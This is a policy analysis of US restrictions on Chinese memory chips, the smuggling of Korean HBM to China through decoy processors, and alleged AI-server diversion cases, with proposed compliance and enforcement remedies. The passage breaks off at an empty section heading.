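American companies may buy CXMT's standard chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, notes that the Entity List included YMTC but not CXMT in August. Listing CXMT would restrict only exports to the company, not purchases from it. But it would make CXMT a riskier supplier, because CXMT could lose access to American equipment and spare parts. AppleMagazine, citing Reuters, says that in June the administration held off listing CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

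The Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies does not ban commercial purchases either, but it makes them embarrassing and is hard to plan around. *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the department published a notice removing CXMT in February 2026, withdrew the notice the same day, and confirmed the listing in June. CXMT argues in its lawsuit that its chips are for civilian and commercial use.

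The firmest restriction is Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. From 23 December 2027, it bans federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. It also covers other companies that Washington finds to be owned by, controlled by or connected to the government of a country of concern. The FAR Council, which writes purchasing rules for the whole government, set out the details in a rule proposed in February 2026, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*.

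| Item containing CXMT memory | Position under the ban from 23 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Notebook for a consumer or private company | Not covered |
| Notebook for a federal agency | Barred, however small the purchase |
| Commercial product with no alternative source | Exempt until 23 December 2028 |
| Spare part for equipment an agency acquired before the start date | Allowed |
| Notebook in a contractor's own office | No general ban |
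| Drone that a ground station in a critical system controls | The agency may not buy the ground station |

The row on contractors' offices follows National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*, which says the ban does not generally prohibit contractors from using such chips themselves.

Under the proposed rule, a company bidding for a federal contract would have to make a reasonable inquiry into the chips in its products and certify that none comes from a barred maker. If it found such a chip, it would have to disclose it so that the agency could consider an exception or waiver. After winning the contract, it would have 72 hours to report any barred chip it discovered or suspected, although the statute allows up to 60 days. It would also have to put the same terms into its subcontracts for electronics.

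A distributor that promptly reports a barred chip in a notebook someone else built is protected from civil liability. A company that assembled the notebook itself is protected only if it also makes a documented effort to find and remove such chips, so a PC maker needs good records before a barred chip turns up.

Federal agencies buy many of the same notebooks as everyone else, and the ban covers off-the-shelf products. A PC maker could build special models for the government, but keeping CXMT memory out of everything it sells in the United States is simpler. Models designed in 2026 may still be on sale when the ban starts, so PC makers have a reason to separate their products early.

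In July John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked the Commerce Department to go further. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), they want a review of whether to put CXMT on the Entity List, tighter restrictions on YMTC, and joint action with allies. They also want to stop American companies from buying Chinese memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure, a ban that would not cover a student's laptop. These requests are narrower than the import ban described in Shilov (2026), *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*.

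Patents may be another reason to keep CXMT's chips out of American products. Seven senators asked Apple in July whether CXMT and YMTC had licences for the relevant American and allied patents. A rival that believed CXMT infringed a US patent could ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports of products containing the chips. However, a US patent does not cover a notebook made and sold entirely abroad.

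### Separating the notebooks

PC makers often approve memory from several suppliers for the same model, so the factory can fit whichever chips it has. To keep CXMT out of American notebooks, a company has to give up some of that flexibility and assign the American version its own model number and bill of materials, the list of parts the factory may use. If one plant makes both versions, its system should reject a CXMT part when a worker scans it for an American order.

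The company also needs each memory supplier to declare who made the DRAM chips in each batch. The brand on a memory module, a small circuit board carrying several of these chips, is not enough, because the firm that assembles the module may buy chips from more than one maker. Software can read a code stored on the module that identifies the chip maker, but the assembler writes that code. Opening a sample of notebooks and inspecting the chips is a better check, although some module brands print their own markings on the chips too.

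*FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that some companies may have to redesign products to remove banned chips. Memory modules are usually easy to swap, but many thin notebooks have memory soldered to the main board. Their makers need boards with different chips, and more testing if those chips behave differently.

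Repairs can introduce Chinese memory into a product that left the factory without it. For example, a service centre in Texas that draws on a worldwide stock of spare parts may fit a CXMT module to a notebook. Replacing a main board also replaces the memory soldered to it. The maker therefore has to divide its spare parts by market as well, including boards it recovers from returned machines.

Makers have little control over resale. A trader can buy notebooks in Europe and sell them in the United States, where ordinary buyers may legally own them. A distinct model number at least lets federal purchasers identify these notebooks, provided the maker never uses that number for machines it sells in the United States.

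### Apple's request

Apple wants to make a similar division on a much larger scale. It raised MacBook and iPad prices in late June, blaming "unsustainable" memory costs, according to *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026). *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also lobbying for approval to buy from CXMT. Apple did not need permission to buy, but it wanted an assurance that the government would not later put CXMT on the Entity List.

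Reports differ on which devices would contain CXMT chips. *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) describes a plan to use them in devices sold outside the United States, and says Micron lobbied against it. *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (Semafor, 2026) says Apple was testing CXMT memory in iPhones and MacBooks and wanted White House approval to use it in products sold in China. The second plan would require stricter separation, because models for Europe and India would also have to be free of CXMT chips.

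The seven senators, from both parties, doubted that even a China-only limit would last. They argued in a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that once Apple had approved a part, using it worldwide would be "a single procurement decision away" (Office of Senator Schumer, 2026). They are right that approval is the slow and costly step, but the ban on government purchases gives Apple a strong reason not to use the part in products for the United States. Their warning is more persuasive for Europe, where the American ban would matter much less.

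Apple has backed down before. It considered YMTC's flash memory for the iPhone in 2022 and dropped the idea after pressure from Congress.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told The Wall Street Journal on 14 August that the administration opposed Apple's plan and that he had told the company so "plainly". Stanciuc notes that Lutnick had little legal means to stop it. An American company needs a licence to share product information with CXMT or YMTC. A chipmaker would need that information to build a custom part, but Apple can buy standard chips. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said there wasn't much customisation in the memory Apple uses. Apple could still need a licence during testing if its engineers had to tell CXMT how the chips behaved inside an unreleased phone. The senators asked Apple what information it had shared.

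The administration may have had diplomatic reasons to change its mind. A news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) said that Apple had also sought support from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in September. On 24 August, *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* (Evans, 2026) relayed a claim, based largely on one social media post, that after Xi's visit Washington would approve the chips for products sold in China. In early September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring a Chinese supplier. As of early December, there was no clear public sign that the administration had approved the plan or that Apple had bought the chips.

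### Does Chinese memory reach American buyers?

Nikkei's sources say that HP, Asus and Acer sell the notebooks with CXMT memory only outside the United States. That describes the companies' sales plans, and nobody appears to have checked it by opening a sample of notebooks sold there.

Memory modules that consumers buy separately are a more likely route for Chinese memory to reach the United States. TechRadar ran a headline saying that Chinese chips had been found in DDR5 memory from Corsair, an American brand. The headline alone doesn't show which company made the chips or whether Corsair sold the modules in the United States. There is too little evidence to say how common Chinese memory is in American shops.

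Such sales would be lawful, so sellers have little reason to hide them and customs officers have no general reason to look for them. This will matter more to federal suppliers after December 2027. A small computer builder that buys modules from a distributor may not know who made the chips, yet it would have to certify them before selling the machine to an agency. The Commerce Department may publish a list of companies that have certified their own products. The builder could rely on that list instead of tracing each chip, unless it had reason to doubt an entry.

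### Do these purchases pay for CXMT's HBM?

Moolenaar and Whitesides argue that any American purchase of Chinese memory subsidises technology with military uses. According to AppleMagazine, Reuters reported in December 2025 that CXMT planned to raise about $4.2 billion by selling shares, partly to expand into HBM. Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026) reports that CXMT has since listed, and that by August it was playing down the effect of American restrictions in investor filings and seeking more business abroad.

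The notebook purchases are too small to make much difference to those plans. If PC makers put $150 of CXMT memory into each of a million notebooks, far more than the current reports suggest, CXMT would receive $150 million, less than 4 per cent of what it planned to raise from the share sale. Apple could matter much more. If it put $50 of CXMT memory into each of 40 million phones a year, it would pay CXMT $2 billion annually.

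Even that would not all be extra money for CXMT. While its output is sold out, a chip Apple doesn't buy goes to another customer at about the same price. The senators' letter says CXMT became profitable only after the shortage began, and high prices would bring in that profit with or without Apple. Orders for ordinary DRAM may also compete with HBM for CXMT's wafers, though TechRadar says CXMT is prioritizing Huawei's AI work. In late 2025, a lack of equipment was limiting CXMT's conversion to HBM, and money alone could not quickly fix that.

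Apple's purchases would also ease the shortage elsewhere. If CXMT supplied the memory for iPhones sold in China, Apple could use the memory it buys from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in other markets. Some of the freed capacity could go into HBM for American accelerators.

The lawmakers' case is stronger for the years after the shortage. When prices fall, CXMT will need customers for its new factories, and it will find them more easily if Apple and HP have already approved it as a supplier. The three established makers would then lose sales while prices were low, which could reduce their investment in new plants. A temporary purchase would avoid most of this harm if Apple stopped buying when supply recovered. But CXMT might finally be cheaper by then, which would give Apple a strong commercial reason to continue.

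## Following memory through packaging

Samsung and SK Hynix usually lose track of their memory stacks at the packaging firm, because the stacks end up inside other companies' chips. Identifying the memory in a notebook is easier, since a PC maker can open one and look.

In a typical sale, a chip designer orders the stacks and the memory maker sends them straight to the packager, which holds them on the designer's behalf. The packager joins them to the designer's processors, tests the result, charges for the work and ships the finished chips wherever the designer asks. The chips leave under the designer's part number and the processor's export classification. The memory maker has an invoice and a delivery address, but ordinary contracts rarely oblige anyone to tell it how many chips were made or who bought them, and designers tend to treat both as trade secrets.

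The memory maker sometimes doesn't know which company's chip its stacks will go into. A distributor may buy the stacks and resell them, or a design-services firm, which designs chips for other companies, may order them for a client.

Processor plants have a similar problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its January 2025 due diligence rule that a plant cannot be sure what a separate packager will build from its dies, and that contracts may bar it from examining the design. BIS therefore named 24 vetted packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and ASE, whose transistor counts for finished chips it would accept. If one of them attests that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the exporter need not presume that the chip is an advanced accelerator.

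This check can catch a powerful processor that a designer has passed off as a weak one, but not a weak processor whose only purpose is to carry powerful memory, because the packager's count is accurate and the chip passes. In its 2023 guidance, BIS treated HBM as a clue that the processor beside it was powerful, telling chip plants to be suspicious of packages that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. The January 2025 rule added no warning about HBM beside a processor too slow to use it. BIS tightened its presumptions in November 2026, but the summary of that rule doesn't mention such a warning either.

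### Samsung stacks through Taiwan

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that Samsung memory was still reaching China in this way. They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese design-services firm. SPIL, a Taiwanese packager, joined the stacks to a cheap processor, and Faraday shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suspected that the firms had made removal easy on purpose. On this account, Samsung sold the stacks to CoAsia and did not deal directly with the companies that packaged and exported them.

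In January 2025, BIS put SPIL's parent company, ASE Technology Holding, on its list of approved packagers. The approval concerned whether a packager's transistor counts are reliable, and nobody has suggested that SPIL miscounted.

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that recovering the memory was impossible, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

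The main public evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose steeply just after the ban began. Companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, so outsiders could see CoAsia's rise and then fall. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues concluded from the return to normal revenues that the trade had stopped. They credited their own disclosures, made privately in late January and publicly in April, with ending it, but cautioned that HBM could still be reaching China from other sources.

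That is reasonable evidence that these firms had stopped, but it doesn't rule out that another distributor or an unlisted company had taken over. A distributor's revenue also moves with memory prices, so a small trade could continue without standing out.

### Samsung and SK Hynix stacks through Hong Kong

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, described a method that had begun to catch on among smugglers. Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, summarises the account. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packagers in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix stacks to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors. Couriers carry them to the mainland, where workshops remove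 the memory, though many stacks break, and throw the processors away.

The memory has improved since the Taiwanese case. The dealers quoted a price for HBM3E, which delivers nearly three times as much data per second per stack as HBM2E.

US rules treat Hong Kong and the mainland alike, so a package that qualified for the exemption for memory built into processors could go to Shenzhen by ordinary freight. Carrying it across the border by hand suggests that the sellers doubt their legal position or want to avoid Chinese customs. They have reason to doubt it, because the exemption covers only packages whose main function is processing. TechRadar points out that this is hard to argue when nearly all the value is in the memory.

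Samsung and SK Hynix both told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements can be true even if the report is accurate, because the smugglers place orders through companies that look like ordinary chip designers, and the eventual buyers are mostly Huawei's customers, not Huawei.

The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. But it gave no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or breakage rates, and it said the full extent of the trade was unclear. Dealers also have reason to exaggerate, since they can ask for more money if buyers believe there is a shortage.

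Chinese firms lawfully stockpiled millions of high-bandwidth memory stacks in 2024, so finding Korean memory inside a Huawei chip would not establish that it was exported illegally. The date of manufacture would be more useful, because a Samsung or SK Hynix stack made in 2026, unlike one made in 2024, could not have come from the stockpile.

### What a stack costs in China

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack that sold in China for several hundred dollars a year earlier now cost about $4,000. An AI chip typically needs six to eight stacks, so its memory alone would cost $24,000 to $32,000, according to 서 (2026), in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*. At the upper end, the memory for one Chinese accelerator would cost about as much as an H200 sold through legal channels. Buyers may still find this worthwhile, because mainland sellers were asking more than $100,000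 per accelerator for H200 servers in late October.

The price shows that Chinese buyers want much more HBM than they can get. It rose at least fivefold while, by one smuggler's account, many rivals were entering the business. If smugglers could bring in as much as they liked, competition among them would have pushed the price down towards their costs.

Part of the price rise is worldwide. SK Hynix said in April that it expected demand for HBM to outpace supply for several years, according to DIGITIMES's *NEWS TAGGED HBM*. Ordinary DRAM roughly tripled in price over 18 months. If HBM prices had also tripled, a $400 stack would cost $1,200, and the remaining $2,800 of the price in China would be the premium for buying there.

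The autumn 2025 price of several hundred dollars was probably not far above what buyers paid elsewhere, which suggests that Chinese firms still had enough stockpiled memory then. The low price also fits SemiAnalysis's judgement that the Taiwanese trade had ended, since continuing it would have brought little profit. If the broker is right about both prices, the tenfold rise suggests that the stockpile ran short during 2026.

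Huawei's dealings with its customers also suggest that it is short of memory. Huawei reportedly told some of them that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some to find that memory themselves. It would have little reason to ask if it had enough in stock. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and expects that Chinese-made memory will not let China catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

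The request also makes the trade harder to police. Huawei is on the Entity List, so compliance departments know to refuse it. But its customers include many Chinese companies that are not on any such list, and each may buy a few thousand stacks through a different broker. These customers also take on the risk of overpaying or of buying stacks that no longer work.

### When smuggling pays

For a shipment to pay, the price in China (*R*) less the price elsewhere (*P*) has to exceed the smuggler's costs (*c*) plus the expected loss from being caught (*qL*). Smugglers who hide stacks in packages also break some of them. If a share *s* still works at the end, the condition becomes

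*sR* − *P* > *c* + *qL*.

Nobody has published a smuggler's accounts, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a stack costs $1,000 on the open market, allowing for the shortage, and that the processor, packaging, transport and removal add $500. Without any risk of being caught, the profit or loss on each stack bought would be:

| Price in China | 30 per cent still work | 50 per cent still work | 70 per cent still work |
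|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$900 | −$500 | −$100 |
| $3,000 | −$600 | $0 | $600 |
| $4,000 | −$300 | $500 | $1,300 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

At $4,000 a stack, the smuggler breaks even when three stacks in eight survive. In autumn 2025, when a stack sold for several hundred dollars, the smuggler would have lost money even with no breakage. So a report of heavy breakage doesn't by itself make the Hong Kong account implausible, provided the $4,000 price is about right.

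If half the stacks survive and sell for $4,000 each, a seizure costs the smuggler $2,000 in lost sales for each stack bought. Officials would have to seize a quarter of all shipments to eliminate the $500 profit, far more than any customs service is likely to catch when the goods look like ordinary processors. If each seizure also brought a fine of $8,000 a stack, seizing one shipment in twenty would be enough.

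A smuggler who designs a processor for the purpose also has to recover the design cost. If that cost is $5 million, recovering it at $500 per stack takes 10,000 stacks. About 5,000 of them would survive, enough for 625 accelerators with eight stacks each. An order of 10,000 stacks is tiny for Samsung, so a memory maker is unlikely to spot the trade from volume alone.

### What a memory maker can ask of a packager

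The licence exception for older HBM is a starting point. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) requires written confirmation from some packagers and treats it as an export control document, so the company has to keep it and give BIS a copy on request. A memory maker could require the same confirmation in all its contracts. The exception requires other packagers to send every finished chip back for counting, but this would be impractical for all HBM because TSMC would have to send every Nvidia accelerator to Korea before Nvidia could sell it.

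It could also ask for a regular count. The stacks a packager received should equal those in finished chips, plus those scrapped, plus those still in store. Suppose a packager received 100,000 stacks, used 91,200 in 11,400 chips with eight each, scrapped 6,000 and has 2,300 left. That leaves 500 missing, or 0.5 per cent. This is below the 1 per cent at which BIS requires an explanation under the licence exception, but at $4,000 each they would be worth $2 million in China.

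The 6,000 scrapped stacks deserve more attention than the 500 missing ones. A package can fail because of its processor while its memory still works, so rejected packages may contain usable stacks. The maker can ask the packager to record the serial number of each scrapped stack and to either return the rejects or destroy them in front of a witness. It can also compare scrap rates between packagers. One that regularly scraps twice as many stacks as others doing similar work has either a quality problem or a theft problem.

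Counts and scrap records protect against people taking loose stacks from a packaging plant, but not against decoy processors, because their stacks leave the plant inside finished chips and the counts match.

To catch a decoy, the maker has to ask what the finished chip is for. A designer who orders HBM3E should be able to provide a datasheet, a price, at least one named customer and a reason why the processor needs memory that fast. Dividing the chip's memory bandwidth by its total processing performance (TPP) is an easy, rough test of the last point. The H100 has 0.2 gigabytes per second for each unit of TPP and the H200 has 0.3. Even the H20, which pairs a deliberately weakened processor with fast memory, has only 1.7. A processor with a TPP of 100 and a single HBM3E stack would have nearly 12.

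A high ratio isn't proof on its own. Some router chips use HBM to hold network traffic and do almost no AI computing, so they would score far above the H20. But the maker of a router chip can name the routers that use the chip.

To vet customers, the memory maker could adapt the form that BIS wrote in January 2025 for plants making advanced processors. It covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party is on a US restriction list, whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Overpaying is an especially good warning sign during a shortage, because a smuggler expecting $4,000 a stack has a commercial reason to outbid Nvidia's suppliers for HBM3E that a small designer with a weak processor lacks.

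Memory makers lose less business by asking these questions than they did in early 2025. Few customers outside China wanted Samsung's HBM2E then, so a distributor with a willing buyer had little reason to ask what the buyer was making. In late 2026, a maker that turns away a doubtful order can sell the stacks to someone else.

서 reports that Samsung and SK Hynix could also come under American scrutiny if their memory turns up in Chinese AI chips, even if they never exported it to China. The precedent is TSMC, which the US government investigated after its dies appeared in a Huawei product.

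### Proposed remedies and their cost

A proposal in AI Frontiers would have BIS issue a formal warning to chipmakers, packagers and their suppliers about orders that package advanced HBM in a way that makes it easy to remove. Under BIS's usual practice, an exporter that sees a warning sign has to investigate, and if it can't resolve the doubt, it has to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence. This would add little work for lawful trade, because most HBM goes into accelerators whose purpose is obvious, and the designer of an unusual chip would have to explain it once rather than for every shipment.

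The burden would fall mainly on small firms with unusual designs. In January 2025 BIS also published a list of 33 approved chip designers, including AMD, Intel, and Broadcom, Cisco, Nokia and Marvell, which make networking equipment or chips. If BIS excused those companies from the extra questions, the delays would mostly affect start-ups and university groups. A few weeks' delay also matters most to these customers, since a small designer may have money for only one production run.

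A warning would have limited effect on a packager that is part of the scheme, but it would remove the defence of ignorance, which should make prosecution easier. AI Frontiers argues that punishing any company that knowingly broke the rules in the Taiwanese case would deter others.

A binding limit on removable memory would go further than a warning, but it is hard to define. Faraday's president said removal was impossible, while The Information's sources describe workshops doing it routinely and breaking many stacks. Any joint can be separated if the person doing it accepts enough damage, so a rule requiring permanent attachment would lead to disputes over what "permanent" means. BIS could instead set a test in which a laboratory tries to remove the stacks from sample chips and counts how many still work. On the assumed costs above, smuggling would be unprofitable at $4,000 if fewer than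 three stacks in eight survived removal, though the price in China might then rise.

Most makers of large accelerators already attach their stacks firmly so that the chips withstand years of heating and cooling. They would probably pass such a test without changing anything, but would still have to pay for testing and wait for the result. Firms trying new packaging methods would bear more of the cost, particularly those hoping to replace faulty stacks instead of discarding a whole chip.

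BIS could treat any package with HBM and a very weak processor as memory, regardless of how the HBM is attached. That would close the route more reliably, but exporters would need a licence to send some router chips to China, which BIS would normally refuse.

AI Frontiers also supports rewards for whistleblowers, as proposed in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. The bill would let people report anonymously and fund the rewards from the penalties collected. The Hong Kong trade needs designers, packaging engineers, couriers, technicians and brokers, so many people know enough to report it. One smuggler who orders memory in Korea told The Information that the growing number of competitors made discovery more likely. He expected Korean and American enforcement to tighten and planned to sell most of his company in 2027.

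Under the assumed figures, smugglers would earn $5 million on 10,000 stacks before design costs, while a penalty of $8,000 a stack would total $80 million. A reward of one-tenth of the penalty would be $8 million, more than the whole profit, so anyone in the scheme would do better by reporting it than by taking a share. But the government has to collect the penalty before it can pay a reward, and a small design firm set up to order memory won't have $80 million. Rewards would therefore work best where a large packager or distributor knowingly took part and could pay the penalty.

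Lawful companies would not pay for the rewards, but they would have to answer mistaken or malicious reports. Packagers handle confidential designs from competing customers, some of whom would worry about what an employee might hand over as evidence. BIS, already short of staff, would also have to follow up on the tips.

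## Checking who the buyer is

Smugglers can order Korean memory through small design firms because those firms look like ordinary customers. The seller's compliance staff have to tell smugglers from legitimate customers before the goods ship, mostly from documents the customer supplies. The best-documented failures involve servers, but selling a server to the wrong buyer also diverts memory, since a server with eight H200 accelerators holds 48 stacks of HBM.

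### What a seller asks

Staff first check the names of the buyer, its directors, its bank and its freight agent against the Entity List and other restriction lists. Software does this in seconds, but it catches only buyers who give their real names. Staff then trace the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent, which takes longer and may require searching company registers in several countries.

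The stated use should fit the buyer's business. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that a firm called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer for Nvidia processors bound for China. Such an order would have been hard for even a busy estate agency to explain. Prosecutors said Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

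A buyer of servers also needs somewhere to run them. An eight-accelerator server draws 10 kilowatts or more at full load, so a thousand of them need at least 10 megawatts, plus cooling. Few buildings can supply that. The seller can ask for the data centre lease and the electricity supply agreement, then call the landlord and the electricity company to confirm them.

The last things to check are payment and freight. The company that pays should be the one that ordered, and the goods should go to the place where the buyer will use them. A freight company can legitimately handle the delivery, but it has no use for accelerators itself.

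BIS publishes warning signs in the "know your customer" guidance attached to its regulations. A buyer may have little business history, offer cash for something buyers normally finance, know little about the product, or refuse installation or maintenance. Delivery dates may be vague, or a freight company may be named as the final destination. In 2025 BIS added signs specific to accelerators, such as a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling.

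None of these signs proves diversion, and a start-up may show several of them, but a seller that sees one has to look into it. Under the regulations, a seller that is aware diversion is highly probable counts as knowing about it, and officials may infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided finding out.

### Servers for a company that could not use them

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro): Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, former general manager of its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers that it could not use, and that about $510 million of them reached China in spring 2025. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026)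 describes the whole $2.5 billion as a diversion scheme. Prosecutors have tied only about a fifth of that to particular shipments, so the larger figure is better read as the total value of the suspicious buyer's purchases.

If the allegation is right, checking whether the buyer had enough data-centre capacity should have stopped these sales early. At $280,000 to $500,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys roughly 5,000 to 9,000 machines, which would need 50 to 90 megawatts before cooling. A data centre that size takes years to plan and is hard to hide, so a buyer that had one could easily have shown it to Supermicro.

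In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team checked the buyer's stock and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China, some in unmarked boxes. They also say that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. An electricity bill would have been harder to fake than a room of servers, since 2,107 working servers would draw more than 20 megawatts and the dummies almost no power.

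Government inspectors were allegedly deceived in the same way. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors have a recording from 18 December 2025 of Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department visit. They say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

Two of the accused in this case held senior posts at the seller, which sets it apart from cases where a shell company fools a distant seller. A compliance department finds it hard to refuse a customer whom a co-founder wants to keep. Something similar may have happened in Taiwan, where prosecutors charged nine people in August over exports of AI servers to China, including one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). A seller can reduce the risk by having its compliance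 staff report to the board and withholding sales commissions until someone independent has confirmed where the goods are.

Prosecutors widened the New York case on 8 December by charging Shuwei "Sam" Shao with conspiring with Liaw and Chang, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. All three defendants face one count each of conspiring to violate the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

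| Case | Main allegation | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York: Sun | Helped divert Supermicro servers to China | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing due 8 September 2027 |
| New York: Liaw | Same scheme | Pleaded not guilty; due in court 3 May 2027 |
| New York: Chang | Same scheme | Charged; at large in Taiwan, according to prosecutors |
| New York: Shao | Conspired with Liaw and Chang | Newly charged |
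| Los Angeles: Greg Lui | Smuggled over $300 million of servers | Arrested 1 October 2026; charged on three counts |
| Keelung, Taiwan: nine people | 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 accelerators entered China | Charged 24 August 2026 |

Sun's conviction is the only one in the table. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. That strengthens the government's case against Liaw, but a jury would still have to decide what Liaw knew. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia in the New York case.

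### A reseller in California

A reseller can supply false paperwork itself. Greg Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a computer reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others used the company to buy restricted servers and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore to China without a licence. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Lui and the others allegedly gave false documents naming permissible users and destinations.

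At the time, a seller did not need a licence to ship such servers to an ordinary customer in Malaysia or Singapore, so a believable name there was enough. Any check on the buyer fell to companies that were earning money from the sale.

Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. That is more than half the value of the servers that Lui allegedly smuggled. Shipping companies rarely buy the goods they move, so a bank or an auditor looking at EarthMade's accounts would have had good reason to ask who was really paying.

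EarthMade's suppliers had less information. In one transaction Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. A supplier delivering within the United States would have seen a domestic sale to an American company in the computer business. At that price, though, $300 million buys more than a thousand servers. A supplier that saw a good part of that volume could have asked a small reseller to name its customers and then written to them.

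The charges are conspiracy to violate the export control law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. An FBI official went further in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors can prove unlicensed exports to China without proving who the final customer was.

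BIS has since closed the simplest version of this route. Exports of advanced accelerators to Malaysia and Singapore now need a licence, so a false customer there has to get past a licensing officer as well as the seller. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. A smuggler could invent an American customer, as prosecutors say happened in a different form with Janford, but BIS would at least have a name and address to check from the exporter's report.

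### Dies ordered for someone else

Chip foundries make processors to other companies' designs, so they have to check the product as well as the customer. In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart, reported finding a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC was already barred from supplying Huawei, but it had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the Bitcoin-hardware company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

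Sophgo was a real chip company with a plausible reason to order processors, so screening its name would have turned up nothing. TSMC had the chip's layout, so its engineers could estimate how powerful it was, but they could not tell from the layout who would receive the finished dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei ended up with millions of them.

BIS responded by making foundries rely much less on what their customers tell them. Its January 2025 rule requires foundries to presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer is a controlled data-centre processor, unless BIS has approved the designer or a vetted count shows that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

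The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced accelerators, and for designers with parents there. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, explains that foundries can no longer rely on the specifications a customer provides. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result. The pause could delay phones, televisions and cars, because many of their chips are made with processes that the rule covers. That is a lot of disruption to catch another case like Sophgo's, although a licensing system that quickly cleared the small chips would prevent most of it.

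The narrower options also apply to designers in Malaysia and Singapore, so a genuine Singaporean start-up may find it harder to get its first chip made. Huawei's obvious alternative would be to use a front company in a country without the licence requirement, where the foundry still relies on the transistor count and its own questions to the customer.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions. The US government does not appear to have announced a penalty since then. A large fine would give other foundries a reason to spend more on checking customers. But TSMC reported the problem itself, and fining it heavily would make other companies slower to come forward.

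### Half-owned by a listed company

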